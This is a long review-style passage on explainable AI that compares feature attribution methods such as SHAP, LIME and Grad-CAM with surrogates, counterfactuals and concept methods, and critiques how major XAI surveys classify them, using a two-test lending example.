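# Surveys of explainable AI as a guide to alternatives to feature attribution

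## Feature attribution and the terms used to sort explanation methods

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that present a machine-learning model's reasoning, workings or behaviour in terms a person can understand. Some methods return a score for each input. Others return a rule, an altered version of the input, a few training cases, or a measure of how much a prediction depends on a concept such as "striped". Surveys collect and sort these methods, so they are a natural place to look for an alternative when one kind of explanation has not answered the question. The usual starting point is feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to a prediction. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that it was the most common type among papers introducing explanation methods, and *Recent Applications of Explainable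 AI (XAI)* (2024) reports that two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, predominate in applied work.

Many models need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that people do without explanations where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long use has shown that a system works, as with postal-code sorting. They trace the need for explanations to incompleteness, meaning that the designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system. A bank may want a fair loan model but lack a full definition of fairness to test it against. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. In such cases accuracy measures only part of what matters, and looking at the model's reasoning is one way to check the rest.

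Another motive for explaining a model is debugging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. Their explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this reliance, which would probably make the classifier do badly on any other collection of text.

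### How SHAP, LIME and gradient heatmaps produce their scores

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, as if one knew nothing about the input. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step usually depends on which features came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The scores add up to the gap between the average prediction and the actual one. In symbols, feature $i$ out of $M$ features receives

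$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction to expect from knowing only the features in $S$. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so for large models software has to estimate the sum or exploit the model's structure. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees, which explained a prediction from 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

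LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small model around a single input. It first describes the input in parts that a person can recognise: the words in a text, or contiguous patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random, runs the model being explained on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original input. Finally, it fits a linear model to the results, using no more than a set number of words or patches, and takes the coefficients as the scores. The scores need to hold only near that input, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that they may fail even there if the model being explained is highly non-linear. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one weights the copies in a particular way and drops the penalty on complexity.

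For networks that classify images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, which needs one backward pass through the network, and mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. But a derivative can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part its derivative is zero, even though the input raised the output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that fine-grained maps for "cat" and "dog" in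 the same photograph look almost alike. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where units respond to things like object parts. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, sums them, and keeps the positive values. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they discuss), but it differs between cat and dog.

### A lender with two tests

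A model with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show what such scores mean. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if income is steady ($x_1 = 1$) and debt is low ($x_2 = 1$), and 0 (reject) otherwise. The four possible kinds of applicant are equally common and only one is approved, so the average prediction is 0.25.

Suppose an applicant has steady income and high debt. If the calculation reveals income first, the expected prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because half the people with steady income also have low debt. Revealing debt then lowers it to 0. If the calculation reveals debt first, the expected prediction drops from 0.25 to 0, and revealing income doesn't change it.

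| Order | Expected prediction | Income's step | Debt's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.25 → 0.5 → 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Debt, then income | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Average of the two | | **+0.125** | **−0.375** |

The numbers add up to the prediction, 0.25 + 0.125 − 0.375 = 0. The large negative score on debt is helpful, since debt prevented approval. The +0.125 on income is harder to interpret. This lender rejects everyone with high debt whatever their income, so income made no difference to this applicant's result. Its score is positive only because income is revealed before debt in one of the two orders.

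The problem is worse for an applicant who fails both tests. Whichever feature comes first takes the expected prediction from 0.25 to 0, and the other adds nothing, so each feature's Shapley value is −0.125. The applicant has to pass both tests to change the outcome, but someone reading those two numbers could reasonably conclude that passing either one would help a little. Another lender's model might add 0.25 to a credit score for each test passed. Its average output is also 0.25, its output for this applicant is also 0, and the Shapley values are again −0.125 each, but with this model passing either test would raise the score. The applicant cannot tell from the Shapley values which lender's model made the decision.

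These scores depend partly on the assumption that all four kinds of applicant are equally common. An applicant who passes both tests scores +0.375 on each feature. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the same figure for a model with the same logic, in which a removal firm hires only people who are male and good at lifting. That figure comes from IME, an older Shapley-based method that treats every combination of features as equally likely. In the paper's example, however, 90% of applicants are men and half of all applicants are good lifters, all of them men. SHAP takes those proportions into account, and for the same successful applicant under the same hiring rule it gave 0.028 to being male and 0.472 to lifting. A Shapley value therefore depends on the population as well as the model, so a change in who applies can change the explanation even if the hiring rule stays the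 same.

This is in slight tension with the best-known argument for SHAP, a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the prediction; a missing feature must score zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. The theorem applies only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be unknown, and there are several possible definitions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) examines three of them. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes as standard the definition that averages the prediction over the cases that share the known values. The marginal version instead draws the unknown features from the whole population, ignoring any correlation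 with the known ones.

The two versions agree for the lender because income and debt are independent, but they differ when features are correlated. Merrick and Taly tried a second removal firm that hires on sex alone. The conditional version gave 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, though the model never uses lifting ability, while the marginal version gave 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that the conditional version also spreads credit between correlated features in linear models. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. The equal split would badly mislead an auditor checking the firm for sex discrimination.

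Merrick and Taly advise choosing the comparison group deliberately. In one of their examples, a model trained on data from Lending Club, a loan company, rejected a high-income borrower. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 when compared with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when compared with accepted applications only. These numbers are small, but the overall gap was only about 0.2. Comparing with approved applicants also fixes part of the problem in the two-test example. The person with steady income and high debt now scores 0 on income, instead of the puzzling +0.125, and −1 on debt. The person who fails both tests scores −0.5 on each, which still doesn't show that both must change.

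### Questions that a list of scores leaves open

That applicant wants to know what to do, and needs a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Here, that would be "steady income and low debt". A loan officer defending the decision may prefer the rule that applied, such as "high debt always leads to rejection". This rule covers half of all applicants and involves no averaging. If the lender's model had learned its rule from old loans, an auditor might ask which of those loans were responsible. Example-based explanations can identify such loans, which scores for income or debt cannot do.

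The remaining gap concerns concepts. The lender example illustrates it poorly because the lender's inputs, unlike pixels, are already ideas that people use. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No selection of image patches can explain that prediction, since the tone is spread over the whole picture. A concept-based explanation would test for the sepia tone directly.

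### Post-hoc or by design, local or global, agnostic or specific

Surveys disagree about much of the classification, but three distinctions recur. They appear in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* and, with slightly different labels, in Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

Post-hoc explanations, such as those from SHAP, LIME and heatmaps, come from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. A model is interpretable by design, or ante-hoc, if it is simple enough to be its own explanation, as the lender's rule is for anyone allowed to read it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting that label without checking it. Researchers had treated attention weights, which control how strongly a language network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but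 later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the network's reasoning.

Scope separates local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global ones, which cover the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim associate local explanations with justifying a decision, such as a rejected loan, and global ones with scientific understanding or the search for bias. Lundberg and colleagues build a global summary from local scores by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset. For the lender, this gives 0.25 for income and 0.25 for debt. These averages correctly show that the two tests matter equally, but not that the model combines them with AND.

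The last distinction is whether a method needs access to the model's internals. A model-agnostic method, such as LIME, needs only inputs and outputs, so it works even on a model that someone else owns and runs. Grad-CAM is model-specific because it uses the internal layers of a convolutional network, so it can't be applied to a decision tree. SHAP has a model-agnostic version based on sampling and faster versions for particular families of model. Users often can't choose between the two kinds of method. A bank that buys credit scores from a vendor, for example, may never have access to the model's internals.

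### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

These labels don't indicate whether an explanation is good, which can mean at least two things. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

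An explanation may also look absurd because the model's reasoning is absurd, as with "Posting" and atheism, and a reader who judges by appearance would reject an accurate explanation. Nauta and colleagues point out that visual inspection cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They also think perfect faithfulness is impossible, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

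### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation, which gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive, has domain experts do the real task. For the lender, that would mean having loan officers work through actual files and counting the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

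Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and an explanation, or state what would have to change for a different output. Lundberg and colleagues ran a similar test on a model with the same structure as the lender's, in which a patient's risk of disease was 80 with both fever and cough and averaged 20 overall. They asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60-point rise between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. This is evidence that SHAP's division of credit seems natural for a patient who has both symptoms. The study did not test what people could do with the scores, and it did not include a case like the lender's hardest one, the applicant who fails both tests.

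Functionally grounded evaluation uses computed measures instead of experiments with people. Examples are the number of conditions in a rule and the drop in a prediction after deleting the highest-scoring features. These measures take little effort to compute and repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the type of explanation is understandable.

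Success on the real task does not guarantee success at the other two levels. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a heatmap over text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the heatmap would be false about the model every time. A trial with loan officers can therefore show that an explanation is useful without testing whether it is faithful.

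## How the major surveys classify explanation methods

Surveys have classified explanation methods by the problem they solve, the kind of model they explain, the form of their output and the stage of development at which someone would use them. One method can therefore correctly appear under several headings, though some placements do conflict. The overlaps also make it harder for a reader who has found SHAP unhelpful to find an alternative, because a method under a different heading may also score features.

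### Schemes that start from the problem or the model

*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) divides the field into four problems. Model explanation means finding an understandable imitation of a whole black box. For the two-test lender, this would be a rule list that copies the model's decisions on all applicants. Outcome explanation means accounting for one output, which for the lender would be giving a reason for one rejection. Model inspection means displaying some property of the black box, such as how its output responds when one input varies. A plot of the lender's approvals against debt would do this. Transparent box design means building a model that needs no separate explanation, which here would be a published lending rule. The scheme separates questions well, but it groups together very different answers to the same question. For example,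 SHAP scores and a counterfactual for the same rejected applicant both belong to outcome explanation.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cover about 400 contributions and begin their classification with the model. They call a model transparent if people can understand it without help, and distinguish three degrees of transparency. A person can work through a simulatable model in their head. In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, even if the whole is too big to hold in mind. People can analyse the behaviour of an algorithmically transparent model mathematically. The lender's two-test rule is simulatable, but a model with several hundred rules would be decomposable at best. The degree of transparency therefore depends on the particular model, and a decision tree can become less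 transparent as it grows.

The survey's summary table marks post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for six families: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models, rule learners, additive models and Bayesian models. According to the text, however, logistic regression may need a visual explanation when the audience has no statistical training. Wording can also affect how well users understand results. In an experiment that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite, users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities, and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies, meaning counts such as 3 people in 100.

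For models that are not transparent, the survey distinguishes six types of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation, explanation by example, simplification and feature relevance. Simplification means training a simpler model to imitate the original, and feature relevance is another name for feature attribution. The survey's table lists simplification or feature relevance as the usual choice for ensembles of decision trees, and feature relevance or visualisation for convolutional networks. These pairings describe what researchers tended to do and don't come from a comparison of how well each type works.

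Barredo Arrieta and colleagues group post-hoc techniques by their inventors' intention, then by technique, and then by data type. A heading such as "simplification" therefore describes what the inventors wanted a method to do, and the data label covers only the data they used. A method labeled for tables may also work well on text, and it may never have been tried on a real loan file.

### Schemes that start from the output or the stage of development

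*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) reviews more than 200 articles that proposed new methods. It keeps four familiar criteria (scope, stage, type of problem and type of input data) and adds the format of the explanation, which can be numeric, rules, text, visual or a mixture. The survey classifies SHAP as numeric, heatmaps as visual and LIME as mixed. Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient for a prediction, produces rules.

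Vilone and Longo classify explanations by format because they expect a developer checking a model's logic to want something different from a member of the public. Format is also easy to judge before trying a method, but it is a poor guide to content. The numeric category includes both SHAP and TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class such as "zebra" is to a concept such as stripes. The numeric and visual categories are also hard to separate, since the survey's own illustrations of numeric explanations include a bar plot and a surface chart.

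Vilone and Longo spread counterfactual methods over three formats. They classify DiCE, which generates several varied counterfactuals for one input, as mixed. They classify Feature Tweaking as numeric because it reports the size of the shift that would move an input into another class. They put GLocalX under rules, although it also suggests changes that would lead to a different outcome. A reader who wants to tell a rejected applicant what to change would have to search all three sections.

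At least one description in the surveys is misleading. Vilone and Longo list influence functions, a method of Koh and Liang, among those that measure how much input features contribute, but influence functions estimate the effect of training cases. An auditor who wanted to know which past loans in the training data influenced a rejection would need this kind of method and would have no reason to look for it among feature scores.

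The two researchers also excluded studies that applied existing methods to a specific problem, such as interpreting a deep-learning model's forecasts on images of cancers. Their reason was sensible, since including such work would have made the review unmanageable. However, those studies are the most likely to show whether a method works where someone wants to use it. A hospital can learn from the review's tables that a method produces heatmaps for images, but not whether radiologists have gained anything from them.

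In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) classify methods by the order in which people build a system. Their review of 410 articles, published between January 2016 and October 2022, has four branches, which cover explaining the data, making the model itself interpretable, explaining a trained model, and assessing explanations. They illustrate the scheme with a classifier that predicts whether an employee earns more than 50,000 a year.

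A separate branch for data is useful because examining the data can sometimes answer a question about a model. In the newsgroup example, LIME exposed the classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", but counting words by class would have exposed the same pattern before anyone trained a model. Such a count would not show whether the trained classifier used the word, so it complements an explanation of the model. Ali and colleagues include heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM in their scheme but say that these do not guarantee that a network is fit for medical diagnosis. In their view, regulators have yet to describe the risky situations in which such systems would have to be shown to work.

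### A merger of more than fifty surveys

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) analysed more than 70 surveys, described over 50 of them, and merged their terms into one scheme with three parts. The first part, the problem definition, covers the task, the type of data and how interpretable the model already is. The second covers the input, output, interactivity and any mathematical constraints of the "explanator", the component that produces explanations. The third covers metrics, which follow Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

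Schwalbe and Finzel's treatment of output is the most useful part of their survey for comparing methods. It separates what an explanation is about, what type of information it gives, and how it is presented. An explanation can be about the model's processing, its inner representations, its training, its uncertainty or the data. The information can be examples, counterfactuals, prototypes, feature importance, rules or several other types, and each can be presented as a picture or as text. SHAP and TCAV both give feature importance, but SHAP is about the model's processing and TCAV is about an inner representation. A bar chart and a heatmap of the same SHAP values differ only in presentation.

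The survey's table of example methods has 47 rows, some of which group several methods, and 29 of those rows include the label "feature importance". This label covers TCAV and influence functions as well as SHAP, so it does little to show whether a method scores inputs, concepts or training cases. The label "contrastive", where a reader would look for counterfactuals, applies to only four methods: LIME, SHAP, CEM, which finds features that must be present or absent for a prediction to stand, and CAIPI, a system through which users correct a model. All four also carry the feature-importance label, so neither label separates SHAP from its alternatives. The survey's text is more helpful because it directs readers to seven reviews of counterfactual and contrastive explanation.

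Schwalbe and Finzel call LIME a corner case because it scores features and also approximates the model's decision boundary with a linear model that could serve as an explanation by itself. Their table also seems to contain a mistake. The text describes partial dependence plots, which average a model's response to one feature over a dataset, as global, and ICE plots as their local equivalent, but in the table ICE has the tick for "global" and partial dependence plots have none.

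The merged scheme was also meant to help researchers find combinations of properties that had been little explored. The table does have such gaps. For instance, none of its contrastive methods is global, so no entry describes in general what separates one class from another. But Schwalbe and Finzel picked the methods by hand for variety and recency, and their search for surveys ended in early 2021, so a gap in the table is only a reason to look further. The missing method may exist, or nobody may have a use for it.

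### Speith's comparison of eleven taxonomies

The schemes so far differ in what they sort by. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) asked whether they at least agree about individual methods. He compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, which he chose as representative rather than through a systematic search. Nearly all of the papers distinguished post-hoc from ante-hoc, local from global, and model-agnostic from model-specific methods. Beyond these shared distinctions, he found four approaches to classification.

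A functioning-based taxonomy sorts methods by how they extract information from a model. Samek and Müller (2019) give the main example. They separate methods that perturb the input from methods that use the model's structure, for instance through gradients, and add "meta-explanation" for methods that aggregate other explanations. A result-based taxonomy sorts methods by their output, which can be feature importance, a surrogate model or examples. McDermid and colleagues (2021) mostly follow this approach but have no category for surrogates. Speith thinks functioning-based taxonomies suit people inventing methods, and result-based ones suit people choosing a method for an application.

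Five of the eleven papers take the conceptual approach, which classifies every method along several separate dimensions. Vilone and Longo use this approach, as do Sokol and Flach, who propose more than 30 dimensions, which Speith considers too many for an overview. The mixed approach uses stage and applicability for the upper branches and places simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side at the bottom. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take this approach, as do Angelov and colleagues (2021), Belle and Papantonis (2021), and Minh and colleagues (2021).

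The table below is a shortened version of Speith's comparison. The last column gives Vilone and Longo's output formats, and a dash means the taxonomy has no clear entry. DeepLIFT is an attribution method for neural networks that compares an input with a reference input.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
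| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogate | Mixed |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | – | Numeric |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local | Example-based | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbation | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Structure | Visual |
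| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numeric |

Some of the disagreement is only about names. Of the three classifications given to LIME, "surrogate model" and "simplification" refer to the same category. Speith considers "simplification" the worse name because a reader could take it to mean altering the original model. The remaining difference is whether to classify LIME as a surrogate or as feature importance, and both fit because LIME reports the coefficients of its small linear model.

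The two labels for counterfactuals are also compatible. A counterfactual is local because it concerns one applicant, and example-based because it presents an altered version of that applicant. Belle and Papantonis discuss counterfactuals in their section on simplification, so even a reader who knows their scheme could look in the wrong place. For TCAV, "concept model" refers to the units of the explanation, and "meta-explanation" probably refers to how TCAV combines measurements from many images into one number per class.

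Two taxonomies sort methods by the same property but classify integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in opposite ways. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with those that use the model's structure. A likely reason is that each method does some of both, so neither fits in only one category. Integrated gradients takes derivatives, which depend on the model's structure, but takes them at a series of altered inputs between the baseline and the real input. DeepLIFT passes differences back through the network's layers, but measures those differences from an altered input.

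### Looking for an alternative to SHAP

The whole bottom level of the mixed taxonomies has the same fault, because its categories are based on different criteria. "Simplification" describes what a method builds, "feature relevance" what it reports, "visual" how it presents the result, and "local" the scope of the explanation. LIME applied to a photograph fits all four categories, since it trains a simpler model, scores image patches, highlights them in the picture and explains only that picture.

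Minh and colleagues acknowledge that a method can belong to several categories, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues place LIME under both simplification and local explanation. Other surveys separate the categories more strictly than the methods justify. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, leave no place for visual or local explanations among model-specific methods. Speith objects that gradient heatmaps are visual and usually local, yet also model-specific because computing them requires the model's internals. He recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because it brings together the most important distinctions, but later warns that its layout is highly misleading, a problem newcomers are least able to correct for.

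A reader who finds SHAP under feature relevance in such a taxonomy can try three other categories and still get one score per feature. The best-known method under "simplification" is LIME, whose regression can itself return Shapley values. The "visual" category leads to heatmaps, which are also attributions, and the "local" category includes LIME again.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and pass over a real alternative because it shares a label with SHAP. For example, a reader who has ruled out numeric explanations could miss TCAV, which scores a concept rather than an input feature. Filtering by scope is also unreliable, because surveys label SHAP differently. Vilone and Longo classify SHAP as global and its version for decision trees as local, while Schwalbe and Finzel classify SHAP as local. SHAP scores explain single predictions, but people often average them into a global summary,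 which may be why Vilone and Longo call it global.

Comparing the content of explanations for a specific case is therefore safer than comparing the surveys' category names. "Debt: −0.375" and a coloured bar beside the word "debt" are the same explanation in two formats, but "You would have been approved with steady income and low debt" is a different explanation, whether a survey classifies it as local, example-based or mixed.

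### Combined taxonomies, reviews of reviews and GFGE

To address the confusion, Speith proposes a taxonomy that keeps all the dimensions instead of choosing between them. It has separate entries for stage, scope, applicability, functioning, result and output format, plus others such as the type of data. A method can have more than one label within a dimension, so LIME is both a surrogate and a form of feature relevance. This removes most of the disagreements in the table above. Speith would also like a searchable database of methods classified this way and a decision tree for choosing among them.

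The combined scheme is less helpful with the alternatives themselves. Its "result" dimension has only three values: surrogate models, feature relevance and examples. Speith assigns both counterfactuals and TCAV to feature relevance because both indicate which features matter. He recognises that counterfactuals use input features while TCAV uses user-defined concepts, and suggests subcategories to separate them. But a reader looking for alternatives to feature relevance will still find two of the main ones classified under it. The classification also seems wrong for counterfactuals, because they give a combination of changes that would be enough for a different outcome, which attribution scores don't provide.

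Speith also suggests a more ambitious dimension, fidelity (another word for faithfulness). Readers can usually classify a method on the other dimensions from the paper that introduced it, but measuring faithfulness requires experiments, and the results may depend on the model and the data. Speith expects model-specific methods to be more faithful because they use the model's internals, but the doubts about attention weights suggest that using internals does not guarantee faithfulness.

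Another response is to review the surveys themselves, as Schwalbe and Finzel do. They describe an earlier review of this kind, by Vilone and Longo, that covers 53 survey articles. *XAIR* organizes its review of surveys around the software development process. These reviews help readers find surveys on particular topics, such as medical images or recommendation systems. They do little to settle a disputed classification, because counting how many surveys use a label only measures the label's popularity. Classifying DeepLIFT, for example, requires examining the method itself.

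In October 2026, Zhong (2026) proposed the General Framework for Generating Explanations (*GFGE*), which describes an explanation as a series of operations instead of placing each method in a category. The operations have five roles: interpreting data, interpreting the model, interpreting its output, optional post-hoc analysis, and combining the findings into something a person can be told. A graph records which operations depend on others, and evidence records list the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim. Zhong argues for this approach because hybrid methods can have several correct labels, none of which shows the order of the operations.

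The lender example illustrates why the order could matter. Some methods use SHAP to choose features, then change those features to search for a counterfactual. For the applicant who fails both tests, income and debt have the same SHAP value, −0.125, and a search that changed only one of them would end in another rejection. "Local, post-hoc, counterfactual" would describe this method correctly, but an analyst couldn't identify the fault from that description. A record that the search took its candidate features from SHAP would help the analyst locate it.

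Zhong applies the GFGE framework to attribution, surrogates, counterfactuals, concepts and prototypes, rules, argumentation and language models, and then to three boundary cases. The paper also compares what GFGE records with what two other frameworks record, one of them Schwalbe and Finzel's. These exercises test only how well GFGE describes methods. Zhong did the coding, chose the cases for variety, and states that mapping a method does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them. GFGE may be a good format for documenting explanations, but only an experiment with analysts could show whether those who keep such records catch more errors.

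### What the older schemes leave out about language models

Most of these taxonomies were developed when the typical model to explain was a classifier. The table of model families in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues ends with recurrent neural networks. These networks process text one step at a time and were the usual choice for language before transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Several of the text tools that Vilone and Longo describe, such as LSTMVis, display the internal states of recurrent networks. Schwalbe and Finzel list clustering, regression, classification, detection and segmentation as the typical tasks. They leave out text generation but mention natural language processing as a growing area for explanation.

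Several of the categories assume a single, well-defined output, so adding a row for language models would not be enough. Feature attribution divides a number, such as the score for "reject", among the input features. A language model writing a paragraph produces probabilities for each successive piece of text, so the direct equivalent is a separate set of scores for each piece. Those scores could help explain why a particular word appeared, but a reader more often wants to know why the paragraph recommends rejecting the loan. Counterfactuals need a definition of a different outcome, and a reworded answer with the same meaning should presumably not count as one. A global explanation of the lender's model is one short rule, but a general-purpose language model performs so many tasks that it is unclear what a global explanation of it would contain.

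Textual explanation has changed the most. Vilone and Longo give the example of a system that explains an image classifier by stating that a bird is a Brewer Blackbird because it has a white eye and a long pointy black beak. Researchers had to build that system specially, whereas a language model will give reasons for its answer whenever a user asks, generating them in the same way as any other text. A scheme based on format classes both as "textual", which doesn't separate an account of what the model computed from a plausible story about it. With language models, the main thing a user needs to know is often which of the two they are reading.

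Newer work has begun to cover generative AI. Longo (2024) includes it in a road map for the field, and Zhong uses a language-model explanation method as one of GFGE's boundary cases. Zhong also cites a review by Cai and colleagues that is specific to large language models and examines whether interpreting a model makes it possible to intervene in it and improve it. That question is relevant to developers, but a rejected applicant would need a different kind of explanation from the same model.

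## Surrogate models, rules and counterfactuals

An auditor checking the lender, or an applicant the lender has rejected, usually can't inspect the model's internals. Several alternatives to feature attribution work without that access. They run the model on chosen inputs, record the outputs, and turn the results into a small tree, a curve, a rule or an altered application.

### A small tree in place of the whole model

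A global surrogate imitates a model over the full range of inputs, so it suits someone who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) use a decision tree as the surrogate in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Their algorithm first fits a probability distribution to the training inputs so that it can generate new ones. It then grows the tree from a single leaf. To split a leaf, it generates inputs that meet every condition on the path to that leaf, labels them by running the black box, and finds the threshold on one feature that best separates the labels. It makes the most useful split available and repeats until the tree reaches a chosen size. An ordinary tree algorithm has only the original data, so after a few splits it has few examples in each leaf from which to choose the next split.

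Surrogates are usually judged by fidelity, their agreement with the model on inputs not used to fit them. On twelve benchmark problems, the trees of Bastani and colleagues matched the models more closely than trees from CART, a standard algorithm. For a random forest trained on prostate-cancer data, their tree had an F1 score of 0.900 and CART's had 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. A surrogate with high fidelity can still predict poorly. The diabetes-risk model in their study had an F1 score of only 0.24 against patients' real outcomes, and a perfect surrogate would have made the same mistakes.

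For the lender, a tree with one split on debt might reject everyone with high debt and approve everyone with low debt. It agrees with the model on three of the four kinds of applicant, and is wrong about the person with low debt but no steady income. Adding a split on income makes it agree on all four. But a tree with no splits that rejects everyone also scores 75%, the same as the one-split tree. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the score of a constant guess for comparison, especially where one outcome is rare.

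The first split could have been on income instead, since the two features separate the labels equally well. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model and compared them node by node. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of the nodes matched on average, and with 20,000 samples 67% did (the figures for an older method were 22% and 25%). These figures may understate the agreement, because two trees can differ at every split and still make the same decisions, as the lender's two possible trees do. But the choice of top split may be arbitrary, so the feature it uses isn't necessarily the model's most important one. Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples increases, their trees converge on the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes no exact ties between splits, and it doesn't imply that this ideal tree is close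 to the model.

A surrogate can match every output of a model and still misdescribe its reasoning. Suppose a model rejects people for missed payments, and the applicants in the data who missed payments are the same ones who have high debt. A tree that splits on debt would agree with the model on every applicant, though the model ignores debt. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on outputs external fidelity and agreement on the decision process internal fidelity. The model-agnostic way to check internal fidelity is to compare feature-importance rankings for the surrogate and the original, so checking this alternative to attribution still relies on attribution. Testing both on unusual inputs, such as people with high debt and a perfect payment record, would also expose the difference, but the model may never encounter such applicants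 in practice.

A surrogate with high overall fidelity can still imitate the original model poorly for part of the population. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found accuracy gaps between subgroups of 0 to 13.5% for global surrogates. Training the original models on equal numbers from each group did not eliminate the gaps. A lender that supplies its own surrogate could also choose one that makes its model look good. Popoola and Sheppard describe work on "fairwashing", in which a company builds a proxy model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations.

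A larger tree usually fits better, but *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) stresses that people can follow extracted rules only if their complexity is limited. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) rewrites each path from the root to a leaf as an if-then rule, which produces as many rules as there are paths. A complicated model may have no surrogate that is both short and accurate, which is one reason to explain a single prediction instead.

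### The average effect of one feature

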